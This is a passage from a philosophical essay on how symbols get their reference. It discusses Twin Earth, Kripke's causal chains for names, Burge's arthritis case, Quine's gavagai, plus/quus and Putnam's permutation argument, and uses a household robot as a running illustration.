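Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, replies that embeddings do not leave us free to make up relations, because the measure of distance is fixed in advance and the relations include recognisable ones, such as "is a kind of". The point about distance is right when we compare two sets of embeddings. We cannot change the measure to make a bad match look good, so a good match is a real discovery. But things in the world, such as cats and doormats, have no measure of distance fixed in advance, so someone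 has to decide which of their similarities the symbols should mirror. And we can recognise a relation as "is a kind of" only if we already know what some of the symbols stand for.

A better reply is that R must stand for a real relation, such as resting on or causing, and not for an arbitrary list. This excludes Jupiter and the teaspoon, but it makes meaning depend partly on which relations in the world are real, and not only on the symbols' relations to one another. Different real relations can also share a pattern. Rapaport tells a story about the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who overheard some chemists discussing a difficult molecular structure and thought they were talking about lattice theory, a branch of mathematics. Everything they said made sense to him as mathematics, and when he told them the solution, they understood it as chemistry. Rapaport thinks that such differences do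 not matter until they have practical consequences. But the chemists were talking about molecules, and de Bruijn could not have learned this from the pattern of what they said.

The matching experiments do not remove this difficulty, because they compare one system of representations with another. Søgaard distinguishes weak reference, which relates words to another representation of the world, from strong reference, which relates them to the world itself, and claims evidence only for the weak kind. Ramidi and Scharp illustrate the difference with dragons, which do not exist. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have almost the same place among the other words of their languages, near those for "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons are close to pictures of serpents and monsters, so all three systems match.

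Ramidi and Scharp think systems match because people experience the same patterns in the world and then write about, photograph and record them. In their view, a symbol has its meaning because the right kind of process produced the system it belongs to. This view is plausible, but it relies on causal contact with the world as well as on relations among symbols.

The computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum claimed that meaning becomes easier to establish as a store of knowledge grows. They said that if someone replaced every name in an enormous database with G001, G002 and so on, we could work out what each name must have been, "using our knowledge of the world". That is probably true, but only because we, like Armstrong's English reader with the key, would start with concepts that already have meaning.

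Suppose the household robot had hundreds of symbols instead of three, and the family bought a second robot with different symbols. By comparing only how each robot's symbols relate to one another, a program might discover that G17 in the first robot corresponds to K52 in the second. If K52 responds to Tib through a camera, that is a good reason to interpret G17 as a symbol for Tib. If neither robot has ever had a camera, we learn only that they use the two symbols in the same way. For example, two robots that had each stored the plot of the same novel would match perfectly, but their symbols for the heroine's cat would not refer to a real cat.

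## The view that the language community fixes meaning

Most people have symbols for things they know very little about. Someone may know only that a beech is a kind of tree, and may never have knowingly seen a beech or an elm. Everything she infers from BEECH would follow equally well from ELM. Some philosophers think that such a symbol gets its reference from the public word linked to it, and that the word gets its reference from how other people use it. If they are right, links matter more for these symbols than they did for the robot's G17.

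### Twin Earth

In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) attacks two assumptions that philosophers had long held together. One is that to know a word's meaning is to be in a certain psychological state. The other is that a word's meaning determines its *extension*, the set of things it applies to. If both were true, two people in the same psychological state would have to use a word for the same things.

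Putnam imagines a planet called Twin Earth, which is very much like Earth and where people also speak English. People there use "water" for the liquid that fills their lakes and falls as rain, but this liquid is not H₂O. It has a long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ, and in ordinary conditions nobody can tell it from water. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" meant the same on both planets. Once they discovered the liquid's composition, they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ.

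Putnam then goes back to 1750, when nobody on either planet knew this chemistry. Oscar, on Earth, and his counterpart on Twin Earth have the same feelings, the same inner speech and matching beliefs about the liquid they each call "water", and only the liquid itself differs. Putnam holds that Oscar's word already referred to H₂O and his counterpart's to XYZ, although scientists would have needed about fifty years to find this out. A speaker's psychological state therefore does not by itself determine what her word applies to.

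Putnam rejects the view that "water" applied to both liquids in 1750 and that chemists later narrowed its meaning. He considers someone who explains the word by pointing to a glass and saying "This is water". She means that water is whatever is the same liquid as what is in the glass, and she assumes that the glass contains what people around her usually call "water". Whether two liquids are the same depends on their important physical properties, which may take a long time to discover. So if Oscar had called a glass of XYZ "water" in 1750, he would have made a mistake that nobody could detect.

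This seems right if speakers care more about what a liquid is made of than about how it looks and tastes, but people do not always care more about composition. They still call both jadeite and nephrite "jade", although chemists can now tell them apart. So surroundings can help to fix reference, but whether they do may depend on what speakers care about when they use the word.

### Elms and beeches

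There were no experts on water in Putnam's 1750, so that story depends on the liquid and not on other people, but another of his examples does depend on them. He says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two are exactly the same. Yet his word "elm" refers to elms, and he would be wrong to call a beech an elm.

Suppose that people on Twin Earth switch the two words and call beeches "elms". Putnam has a duplicate there who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same words running through his head. When the duplicate says "elm", he refers to beeches. The only difference is which tree the people around him call by that name. Putnam concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". (This example also avoids a difficulty with XYZ. Human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar and his counterpart could not really be physical duplicates.)

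Putnam explains this by a *division of linguistic labour*. Many people wear gold rings, some sell them, and a few can test whether a ring is gold. Everyone to whom gold matters needs the word, but most of them can leave the testing to others. The community as a whole therefore has a way of recognising gold that most of its members lack. Putnam compares such a word to a steamship, which needs a crew, rather than a hammer, which one person can use alone. He thinks every language has some words like this, but "chair" is not one of them, and "water" was not one before the rise of chemistry.

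A critic could object that Putnam's two concepts do differ, because he knows that elms are the trees people call "elms". That may well be the only difference between the concepts, and it distinguishes elms from beeches only if other people's use of the word has already settled which trees are elms.

### Names passed from speaker to speaker

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names in his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*. He opposed the theory that a name refers to whoever best fits the descriptions a speaker associates with it.

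The only thing many people know about the mathematician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt actually did the work and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. If the description theory were true, people who said "Gödel" would be talking about Schmidt, because he is the man who fits their belief. Kripke thinks they would obviously still be talking about Gödel and saying something false about him. In a real example, many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for arithmetic. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first, but nobody who says "Peano" is talking about Dedekind.

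Often a speaker has no description that fits only one person. Someone may know that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist, which is equally true of Murray Gell-Mann. Suppose one person knows only this about Feynman and another knows only this about Gell-Mann. Their descriptions are the same, yet they refer to different men, because the names reached them by different routes. Kripke describes such a route roughly as follows:

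1. Feynman's parents give their baby a name, in what Kripke calls an initial "baptism".
2. They use the name when talking to friends, who use it when talking to others.
3. Each new speaker intends to use it for the same person as the speaker she learned it from.
4. Someone at the far end of the chain refers to Feynman, even if she cannot remember where she first heard of him.

A speaker does not need to know anything about the chain of people through which a name reached her. The philosopher Peter Strawson had suggested that a speaker might rely on a description such as "the man Jones calls 'Cicero'". Kripke imagines a woman who learned "Cicero" from people discussing the Roman orator but thinks she learned it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. Strawson's description would make her refer to the spy. Kripke thinks she refers to the orator, because the actual chain determines whom she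 refers to.

Some chains do not preserve reference. "Santa Claus" may go back to a historical saint, but children who use the name are probably not talking about him. A man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark has started a new chain. Kripke says he offers a better picture than the description theory but not a full set of conditions for reference, and that seems fair.

### Arthritis in the thigh

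In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) applies the same kind of reasoning to thoughts. He describes a man who has had arthritis for years. The man correctly believes that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he gives up his belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

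Burge then imagines that the man has the same body, aches and physical history, and hears and says the same words at the same times, but lives in a different language community. Doctors and dictionaries there also apply "arthritis" to various other ailments, including whatever is wrong with his thigh, so he is using the word correctly.

According to Burge, the man in this second situation has no thoughts about arthritis, because no word he knows, including "arthritis," means arthritis. He says the same sentence to his doctor but expresses a different belief. His body and experiences are the same in both situations, so the difference in what he believes must come from the people around him.

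One reply is that the man has his own notion in both situations, which covers aches in the thigh, and is right both times. In the actual situation he has only chosen the wrong word for that notion. But if so, he and his doctor would not have disagreed about his illness, and he could have answered that he had expressed himself badly. Instead, he gives up his belief, which suggests that he had been thinking about the same disease as the doctor.

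The language community does not always fix what a person means by a word. Burge points out that if someone thought "orangutan" was the name of a fruit drink, we would not conclude that he thought he had been drinking apes. It is not clear how much of a word's use a person has to get right before other people's use can settle what he means.

### Surroundings, other speakers and thoughts

One can accept that physical surroundings affect reference without accepting that other speakers do. Nobody in 1750 could have corrected Oscar about XYZ, so his case is no evidence that his symbol depends on experts. A causal theorist like Fodor could say that the symbol means H₂O because that is what Oscar has been in contact with.

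The examples of elms, names and arthritis are better evidence that other speakers matter, but they matter in different ways. Putnam, when he uses "elm", and Burge's patient, when he uses "arthritis", rely on people who know more than they do. Someone who has heard of Feynman relies on the history of the name's use, and nobody in that history needs to be an expert on Feynman.

Burge makes the further claim that thoughts, as well as words, depend on these things. Putnam supposed that Oscar and his counterpart were in the same psychological state, and drew a conclusion only about what their words meant. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind*, a review of Burge's essays, Burge shows that the two men were not in the same state, because they have different thoughts. Meanings are therefore in the head after all, but we identify them partly by what is outside it. Burge's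 conclusion is hard to resist if thoughts have truth conditions. Oscar's thought that there is water in his glass is true only if the glass contains H₂O, while his counterpart's matching thought is true only if his own glass contains XYZ.

*Externalism* is the view that meaning depends partly on what is outside the head. The New Statesman (2025) quotes the philosopher Sarah Sawyer as saying, "We're all externalists now." This is an exaggeration, since Chomsky, for one, denies that words refer to things in the world at all, but it reflects how influential these examples have been.

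### Deference through a link

*Deference* is a speaker's reliance on other speakers to settle what a word applies to. It could work through a link. Suppose the household robot hears the family talking about the elms and beeches in the park. It has no symbol for either tree, so it adds two rows to its table.

| Internal symbol | Word | What the robot has stored about it |
|---|---|---|
| G20 | "elm" | a kind of tree |
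| G21 | "beech" | a kind of tree |

The robot cannot tell the two trees apart with its camera, and it draws the same conclusions from both symbols. So if G20 is about elms, it must be because of the word in its row. The robot got that word from the family, who rely on botanists when they are unsure, and the botanists have examined elms.

Swapping "Tib" and "Mat" seemed only to make the robot confuse two names, because G17 still responded to Tib through the camera. But if someone swapped "elm" and "beech" before the robot had stored anything more, the swap would cause no confusion, and G20 would be the robot's symbol for beeches. The link does determine what a symbol like this refers to, but only by passing on the reference the word already has, as the naval code book does for a flag.

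Many human symbols probably have more than one source. A botany student may start with an ELM symbol that depends entirely on her teachers and later learn to recognise elms for herself. She may still defer to a specialist about an unusual specimen.

Deference could also explain how people with different concepts of a finch, like the participants in Marti and colleagues' experiments, can talk about the same birds. Most of them would presumably accept an ornithologist's judgement about whether a bird was a finch. Deference is less useful for explaining "justice". If two people disagree about whether an inheritance tax is just, there are no experts they both accept, and neither would change her mind because a dictionary definition supported the other's view.

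### Where deference gets its content

Kripke requires each new speaker to intend to use a name for the same person as before. But an intention already has content, so he is using one meaningful mental state to explain another. He takes this intention "as a given", which is reasonable in an account of public names but a more serious problem for anyone explaining what internal symbols mean. If the robot had to think "G20 stands for whatever the family calls 'elm'", it would need symbols for the family and for calling things by names, and those symbols would need their own meaning.

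A defender could answer that these symbols get their meaning in some other way, perhaps from causal contact. That would avoid the circle, but then deference could not fully explain meaning.

The defender could also argue that the intention can be minimal. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, so he cannot be using "Peano" for whoever fits his beliefs, since that would be Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen find it more plausible that a speaker needs only a minimal intention to refer, and they suggest that even a language model might belong to a speech community in the relevant way.

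Perhaps no intention is necessary. The robot could have a habit of keeping one symbol for each word it hears and changing what it has stored when someone corrects it. It would not need to think about this habit, just as it does not think about its grammar rule. The man with the aardvark would be different because he opens a new symbol for his pet instead of adding to his symbol for the emperor. This proposal seems promising, but it does not explain what makes a correction right. If a visitor pointed to a beech and told the robot that it was an elm, the robot would accept that too. We would want to say that the visitor had misled the robot, not changed what G20 was about, but the habit alone does not distinguish the two.

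Another objection is that the community's own words must get their meaning from somewhere. If everyone deferred to someone else about "elm", nobody's use would be connected to any particular kind of tree. Kripke similarly argues that if everyone meant "the man to whom people attribute the proof" by "Gödel", nobody would have attributed the proof to anyone in particular.

The usual reply is that deference comes to an end. Someone named the baby, and botanists have examined the trees. But a botanist who points to an elm is also pointing to a tree, a plant and some bark. Putnam's "same liquid as this" works only if the speaker is already thinking of liquids, and not of drinks or of things in glasses. So the first users need thoughts with content, and the language community explains how meaning spreads more than how it begins. (Kripke later raised the more radical doubt that nothing in a community's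 past use settles which rule its members are following.)

The community may contribute more to a word like "arthritis", by helping to set its meaning as well as passing it on. Doctors could have drawn the boundary differently, as they do in Burge's second situation, and then different ailments would have counted as arthritis. But doctors can decide that arthritis affects only joints because they can already think about joints.

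### Explaining twins alike

On Burge's view, Oscar and his counterpart have different beliefs, even though they are alike inside. Yet if they are thirsty, both will walk to a stream and drink, so it seems natural for psychologists to explain their behaviour in the same way. Behind this is the assumption that psychological states depend only on what is inside the person, which Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, calls "methodological solipsism".

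In 1987, Fodor tried to keep the explanations the same by giving thoughts a second, *narrow* kind of content, which depends only on what is inside the thinker. He treated it as a function that takes the thinker's surroundings and returns the ordinary, or *wide*, content:

- WATER on Earth → H₂O
- WATER on Twin Earth → XYZ

Both men have the same function, and only their surroundings differ. The word "I" works in a similar way. Putnam compared "water" to "I", but he did not conclude that "water" meant the same on both planets.

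Calling this function content is odd, because it is not about anything until we add the surroundings. It is also hard to say which function someone has. Inside Putnam's head, the only difference between ELM and BEECH seems to be the word linked to each, so the function for ELM must return whatever the people around him call "elm". A French speaker equally ignorant about the tree the French call *orme* would then have a different narrow content from Putnam's.

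Psychologists might not need narrow content. The two men's symbols have the same forms and follow the same rules. If the language of thought hypothesis is true, this is enough to explain why their bodies move the same way. Fodor gave up narrow content in the 1990s and relied on the forms of symbols instead, as he did in the case of Oedipus.

Burge rejects the demand to treat the two men alike. According to *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, he thinks examples like his own undermine the assumption that people who are the same inside must have the same psychological states. The way we explain success gives him some support. If someone took both men to a lake of H₂O, they would behave the same way, but only Oscar would get what he wanted. To explain why, we have to mention that he wanted water.

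### What people say when asked

Philosophers have mostly relied on their own judgments about these examples. In *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style* (2004), Machery, Mallon and colleagues tested whether other people share Kripke's judgments. They gave four stories in English to 31 Western students at Rutgers University in New Jersey and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong. Two were like the Gödel story, in which one man steals another's discovery. The other two were like the biblical story of Jonah, who may have been a real person even if nobody did what the story describes. The students chose whom a speaker was "talking about". The table converts their average scores into the percentage of answers that fitted Kripke's view.

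| Students | Gödel stories | Jonah stories |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 57% | 62% |
| Chinese | 32% | 66% |

The groups differed significantly on the Gödel stories but not on the Jonah stories. Machery and colleagues concluded that philosophers should not assume that everyone shares their judgments. But the Chinese students did not consistently follow the description theory. In the Jonah stories, they usually chose the real man, although none of the speaker's beliefs was true of him. Machery and colleagues suggested that students in both groups may have been reluctant to say that the speaker was talking about nobody.

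Researchers later combined 13 studies of this kind, with 4,691 participants. Westerners were indeed more likely to agree with Kripke, but they did so in only 58% of their answers, compared with 50% for East Asians. The results also varied widely, and the researchers calculated that a new test with Westerners could plausibly produce anything from 35% to 77%. People within each group also disagreed a great deal.

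The answers may not reveal what names refer to, because "talking about" might mean either the person the name refers to or the person the speaker has in mind. Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, think researchers should test how people use names, not what they judge about them. They had participants produce their own sentences, and report that the results count decisively against classical description theories.

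Toorman and Haukioja, in *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, doubt that any of these stories test what researchers intend. They replaced the names with made-up words for tools and games, which presumably get their reference from a tool's purpose or a game's rules, not from a chain of use. Many British participants still gave the answer that was supposed to support Kripke. In one experiment, 74% of 85 people gave it for the original Gödel story, and 49% of 80 gave it for the tool version. The gap suggests that names make some difference. But a participant who has just read that Gödel stole the proof can choose the thief simply by repeating the story, which could account for many of the answers.

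In four experiments published in 2020, Kevin Tobia, George Newman and Joshua Knobe tested people's judgments about Twin Earth. Participants tended to say that the liquid there was water in one sense but not in another. If "water" has both senses, Oscar and his counterpart may share one of them, and Putnam's conclusion would then hold only for the other.

Surveys like these can show that a judgment is less widely shared than philosophers thought, but they cannot settle what a name refers to. If Kripke is right, a name's history determines its reference, and speakers can be mistaken about this just as they can be about the grammar they follow. Mallon, Machery and colleagues argue in *Against Arguments from Reference* that, given the variation, philosophers should stop drawing large conclusions from theories of reference. This seems too strong, because the argument against the description theory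 does not rest only on the Gödel example. The theory also has trouble explaining how someone who knows only that Feynman was a famous physicist can refer to him, since she has no description that fits him alone. That problem does not depend on how students in New Jersey or Hong Kong answer questions about Schmidt.

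## The view that nothing fixes one meaning

Some philosophers have argued that questions about what a word refers to, such as whether "Gödel" refers to the thief or to Schmidt, often have no single right answer, even for ordinary words like "rabbit". They mean that more than one assignment of meaning is equally correct given all the relevant facts, not that the right one is hard to discover. They call this *indeterminacy*. Quine, Kripke and Putnam each gave an argument of this kind. Their arguments have different starting points, so a good reply to one may not work against the others.

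### Rabbits and their parts

Quine imagines a translator among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the translator can test the guess that the word means "Lo, a rabbit" once she has worked out the words for "yes" and "no". She points to things and asks "Gavagai?" People say yes to a rabbit of another colour and no to an owl, so she writes "rabbit" in her dictionary.

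Another translator writes "undetached rabbit part", meaning a part still attached to its rabbit, such as an ear. Such a part is in view whenever a rabbit is, so everybody's answers fit his dictionary equally well. They also fit "rabbit stage", which means a rabbit at a single moment, like one frame of a film.

A translator could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. An ear is not a foot, so a yes would show that the speaker means the whole rabbit, but only if the local words in the question mean "is the same as". Each translator can adjust the translation of those words too.

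| Entry for "gavagai" | Entry for the words in the question | What the speaker agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| rabbit | "is the same as" | This is the same rabbit as that |
| undetached rabbit part | "is part of the same rabbit as" | This part belongs to the same rabbit as that part |
| rabbit stage | "is a stage of the same rabbit as" | This stage belongs to the same rabbit as that stage |

All three statements are true, so each translator expects the speaker to say yes.

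Quine concludes that there is no fact about which dictionary is right. He holds that a word's meaning can depend only on how people are disposed to use it in observable circumstances. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes his view of cases that these dispositions don't settle: "so much the worse for the terminology of meaning and likeness of meaning".

Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, yet nobody infers from this that there are no facts about electrons. Quine answered that accepting a theory of nature settles the facts about electrons, but the translators could accept the same complete theory of nature and still disagree about "gavagai". The rabbit example is not enough to support this reply, because the translators in it have only listened to speakers' answers, while a complete theory of nature would describe the speakers' brains and how rabbits affect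 them.

Quine also had a more general argument, in which two translators agree about every sentence that speakers can check by looking, yet attribute to those speakers different theories of the unobservable world. The philosopher Robert Kirk replied that this argument either relies on the rabbit example for its conclusion or fails to establish that conclusion.

### White rabbits, ears and hearts

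Gareth Evans tried in 1975 to work out what the odd dictionaries would have to contain. Suppose the speakers see a brown rabbit with one white foot and deny that there is a white gavagai. A translator who takes "gavagai" to mean rabbit parts has to say what their word for "white" applies to. If it applies to white things, the foot is a white rabbit part and they should have said yes. If it applies only to parts of white rabbits, the translation fails when they use the word for white houses. If it applies to parts of anything white, they should still have said yes, because the toes are parts of a white foot.

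Fodor worried about this too, because rabbits never turn up without undetached rabbit parts, so any law that connects one with RABBIT will also connect the other. In 1993 he proposed that a thinker's inferences could separate the two meanings. The tip of a rabbit's ear is part of a rabbit and part of an ear. If RABBIT meant *undetached rabbit part* and EAR meant *undetached ear part*, a thinker should be willing to think, of the tip, that it is a rabbit and it is an ear. People never think this, so RABBIT does not mean *undetached rabbit part*.

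The test rules out the reading it was designed to exclude, but other readings pass it. RABBIT might refer only to rabbits' hearts. No heart is an ear, so the thinker would still refuse to apply both symbols to one thing. Rabbit stages also pass, since a momentary stage of a whole rabbit is not a stage of an ear. The philosopher Greg Ray published three counterexamples of his own and concluded that Fodor's proposal could not succeed. Brook and Stainton add that a refusal to combine two symbols reflects only how the thinker handles their forms. Fodor identified nothing that makes such refusals match the cases where two symbols cannot both be true of the same thing.

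Brook and Stainton prefer to look more closely at causes. A rabbit can do things that its ear cannot, and they think the rabbit's powers keep RABBIT connected with rabbits. This helps less than it seems to, because the light that lets someone see a rabbit comes from the visible parts of its surface. In *Gavagai again*, Williams (2007) makes a similar point about causal theories in general. Rabbits, their parts and their stages are all in the same place, and whatever has the right causal connection with one typically has it with the others. For this reason, he thinks Quine's example is harder to dismiss than more extravagant ones.

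Williams also takes up Evans's challenge by building the odd interpretations in detail. For example, "The rabbit was running" can be true of a present rabbit stage if an earlier stage, suitably related to it, was running. His formal language covers only a fragment of English, so nobody has yet shown that such interpretations work for the whole language. Evans would say that the ordinary dictionary is simpler and that words apply to things whose boundaries speakers notice. Both points are good reasons to write "rabbit" in the dictionary, but Quine disputes that they also make "rabbit" the right translation.

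### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke sets out an argument that he found in Wittgenstein, without quite endorsing it. Suppose that Mary has added many numbers, but never one as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because what she has always meant by "plus" is another function, *quus*:

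- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum Mary has done fits both plus and quus. For example, 20 plus 30 and 20 quus 30 are both 50. Kripke agrees that the sceptic's suggestion is absurd, but he asks which fact about Mary makes it false.

She might say that she once gave herself an instruction: to count out one heap of marbles, then another, and then count both together. But she has only ever counted small heaps, so the sceptic can reply that perhaps by "count" she meant *quount*. Quounting gives the same answer as counting, except when two heaps have been joined and at least one of them had 57 or more marbles. Then the answer is 5. The sceptic reinterprets "count" as the translators reinterpreted "is the same as", and he can do the same to the words of any further instruction.

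A more promising answer is that Mary was disposed to say 125 all along. Kripke has two objections. Some numbers are so long that she would die before hearing them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. She is also disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry, a theory that defines her meaning by her dispositions will count her wrong answers as right, just as the simple causal theory counted the farmer as right about the horse. We can't avoid these objections by considering only what she would say with unlimited time and no slips, because we need to know which function she means before we can tell which answers are slips.

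Saying that addition is simpler does not answer the sceptic, because simplicity is a reason to prefer one hypothesis about a fact to another, and the sceptic denies that there is any such fact.

How Mary arrives at her answers seems more relevant than Kripke allows. If she works digit by digit, nothing in the procedure checks whether a number has reached 57, so a mind that computed quus would need an extra part to do this. This is a good reason to reject quus, but it does not show that she means addition. Her memory is finite, and her working would be just as correct if she meant a function that matches addition for every number she can handle and gives 5 for longer ones. Kripke discusses machines for this reason. A calculator that prints 5 whenever a number reaches 57 may be a broken adding machine or a working quadding machine. We decide which by asking what its designer wanted, but we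 cannot do this for Mary because nobody designed her.

Kripke's Wittgenstein stops looking for a fact about Mary alone that fixes what she means. People say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and saying so helps them decide whether to trust her with the change in a shop. But the community has also done only finitely many sums. Its agreement explains why people talk about what Mary means, without supplying a fact that determines which function they all mean.

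### Moving every reference at once

Putnam's argument is the most mathematical, although it needs very little mathematics. Suppose the household robot's world contains only the cat, the doormat and a tree. "Tib" and G17 refer to the cat, "Mat" and G18 to the doormat, and "on" and G19 to the relation of resting on, which currently holds only between the cat and the mat. Now suppose we replace the cat with the mat, the mat with the tree and the tree with the cat, wherever they occur in this list of what refers to what.

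| Word and symbol | Ordinary reference | Shifted reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Tib", G17 | the cat | the mat |
| "Mat", G18 | the mat | the tree |
| "on", G19 | holds of (cat, mat) | holds of (mat, tree) |

"Tib is on Mat" was true because "on" applied to the pair (cat, mat). After the shift, the sentence is true if "on" applies to (mat, tree), which it now does, so the sentence is still true. "Mat is on Tib" was false and stays false, because "on" would now have to apply to (tree, mat), and it doesn't.

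"On" now refers to a relation we can call on*, which holds between two things exactly when the thing the first replaced rests on the thing the second replaced. "Tib is on Mat" therefore does not say that the doormat is resting on the tree. The sentence also keeps the right truth value when the world changes. If Tib leaves the mat and climbs the tree, resting on holds of (cat, tree), so on* holds of (mat, cat). "Tib is on Mat" needs on* to hold of (mat, tree), so it becomes false when the cat leaves the mat, as it should.

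The same thing works for any number of objects. Let I be the ordinary interpretation, and let π be a rearrangement that sends each object to exactly one object and leaves none out. Define a new interpretation J:

- a name n refers under J to π(I(n))
- R holds under J of (π(a), π(b)) exactly when R holds under I of (a, b)

Then, for any names m and n:

R(m, n) is true under J
⇔ R holds under J of (π(I(m)), π(I(n)))
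⇔ R holds under I of (I(m), I(n))
⇔ R(m, n) is true under I

Sentences built with "not" and "and" depend only on the truth of their parts, so they agree too. For "something" and "everything", an object a meets a condition under I exactly when π(a) meets it under J. Since π reaches every object, something meets the condition under one interpretation exactly when something does under the other. So every sentence keeps its truth value. In *The Limits of Realism*, Button (2013) traces arguments of this type back to Gottlob Frege in 1893. (Newman's 1928 objection to Russell is a close relative.)

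Putnam's own example made "cat" refer to cherries, though he did not believe that it does. Button explains that Putnam wanted to embarrass philosophers who think that truth is a correspondence between our words and a world independent of us. Putnam asked them which of the many possible correspondences they meant.

The philosopher Vann McGee limited the shifts by requiring a name such as "Tib" to refer to the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. Suppose someone destroys the tree while Tib is lying on the mat. "Tib is on Mat" is still true, but the shift makes "Mat" refer to the tree, which no longer exists. A shift that works in every situation can therefore exchange only things that would exist in the same situations. This excludes a great many shifts, though not obviously all.

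### Why the table of links does not help

The robot's links to words do not fix what its symbols refer to, because the shift changes what the words refer to as well. "Tib" and G17 both referred to the cat before the shift, and both refer to the mat after it. Every row still pairs a symbol with a word that has the same reference, so the robot's translations are as accurate as before.

Storing a description of its own links does not help the robot either. Suppose it has a symbol G22 for the relation of referring and a symbol G23 that names the symbol G17. It can then store G22(G23, G17), which means that the symbol G17 refers to Tib. Its world now has a fourth object, the symbol G17 itself, and we can leave that object where it is.

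- Ordinary interpretation: "refers" holds of (the symbol G17, the cat), and the sentence is true.
- Shifted interpretation: "refers" holds of (the symbol G17, the mat), and the sentence is true.

The robot has told itself what G17 refers to, and it has only acquired two more symbols for us to reinterpret.

### "Just more theory"

A causal theorist will object that the shifted interpretation is wrong, because the cat activates G17 through the camera and the doormat does not. Putnam replies that the causal theory of reference is "just more theory". It consists of sentences, such as "A symbol refers to what activates it". We can add these to everything else we believe, but the shift also reinterprets their words, including "activates". "Tib activates G17" stays true as long as "activates" now means a relation that holds between the mat and the symbol.

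Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, answers that this objection mistakes what the causal theorist requires. She requires an interpretation that follows the causal link itself, rather than one that makes her account of the link true. If causal contact fixes reference, it does so however we interpret the words in her account, and whether or not anybody has a theory about it.

Lewis, following the philosopher Michael Devitt, points out that a causal theory of reference may be true even if its defender seems to lose the argument to Putnam. A sceptic asks what makes reference determinate, and the causal theorist describes the causal link. The sceptic then asks what makes the words in her answer refer determinately. If she repeats her answer, she appears to beg the question, and if she gives another, he asks again. But if her first answer is correct, the causal link has already fixed what its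 words refer to.

Putnam's reply rests on the idea that "We interpret our languages or nothing does". If people made their words refer by deciding how they should refer, any constraint on reference would be one more thing they had said or thought, and Putnam would be right. Lewis concludes that reference is not purely our own doing. He also asks why Putnam thought the argument did not apply to philosophers who believe that the mind grasps objects by some supernatural power. If holding a cat in our hands cannot settle what "cat" refers to, it is hard to see how grasping her by such a power could.

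Lewis's reply seems right, and it is especially persuasive for internal symbols, because nobody ever decided what G17 or a state of someone's brain should refer to. But it shows only that a causal constraint could fix what a symbol refers to. The causal theorist still has to say which causes count, and the horse on the dark night is still as much of a problem for her.

### Some meanings more natural than others

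Lewis appealed to real similarities and differences in the world, not to causes. He thought that some groups of things match these better than others, and so are more natural. Silver things have more in common with each other than metal things do, and metal things more than green things. Random collections have far less in common than any of these. One of his examples is an object made of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. He can refer to it, as he has just done, but it is a poor referent. For Lewis, the correct interpretation of a language is the one that best balances making speakers' beliefs true against giving their words natural referents.

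In the robot's case, the shifted names are no worse than the ordinary ones, since a doormat is as natural an object as a cat. The shifted interpretation is worse because it needs on*, a relation between things whose stand-ins are touching, which scientists would have no use for. Lewis applied the same idea to Kripke's problem. Addition is more natural than quus, and that helps make it what Mary means. The sceptic's objection about simplicity does not apply, because Lewis treats naturalness as part of what makes a meaning correct, not as evidence for some further fact.

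Naturalness does much less to settle whether a word refers to rabbits, rabbit stages or undetached rabbit parts. In a footnote, Lewis allows that the last two may be only slightly less natural than rabbits, if they are less natural at all. He accepts some moderate indeterminacy of this kind.

Cats also seem far from the properties Lewis thought most natural, such as mass and charge. He answers that long chains of definition connect cats to those properties, and that random collections would need far longer chains. Nobody has written out such a chain, so in practice we must rely on our sense of what is natural. Button calls Lewis's requirement something like an article of faith, and adds that even if we accept it, nothing guarantees a single best interpretation.

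It is also odd that naturalness should help determine what words refer to. Putnam called the idea "spooky". It would be less odd if naturalness worked through learning. A child who has seen a few cows extends the word to other cows, and not to a random collection that includes the ones she saw, because cows resemble one another in ways she can detect. But then the causes of her learning would help fix the word's meaning, and Lewis's constraint would no longer be a separate one.

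### Living with more than one right answer

Quine thought that translators should still write "rabbit", because it makes conversation easier, and should be suspicious of any dictionary that has people constantly saying silly things. He denied only that these habits reveal a hidden fact about meaning. People can still say in their own language that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, since that sentence is true under every dictionary that adjusts its other entries to match.

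Several philosophers, including Searle, find this unacceptable, because people surely know whether they themselves mean rabbits or rabbit parts. A Quinean can answer that the words "I mean rabbits, not parts of rabbits" can be reinterpreted in the same way as any others. This answer is consistent, but accepting it means giving up something that most people feel surer of than they do of any premise in Quine's argument.

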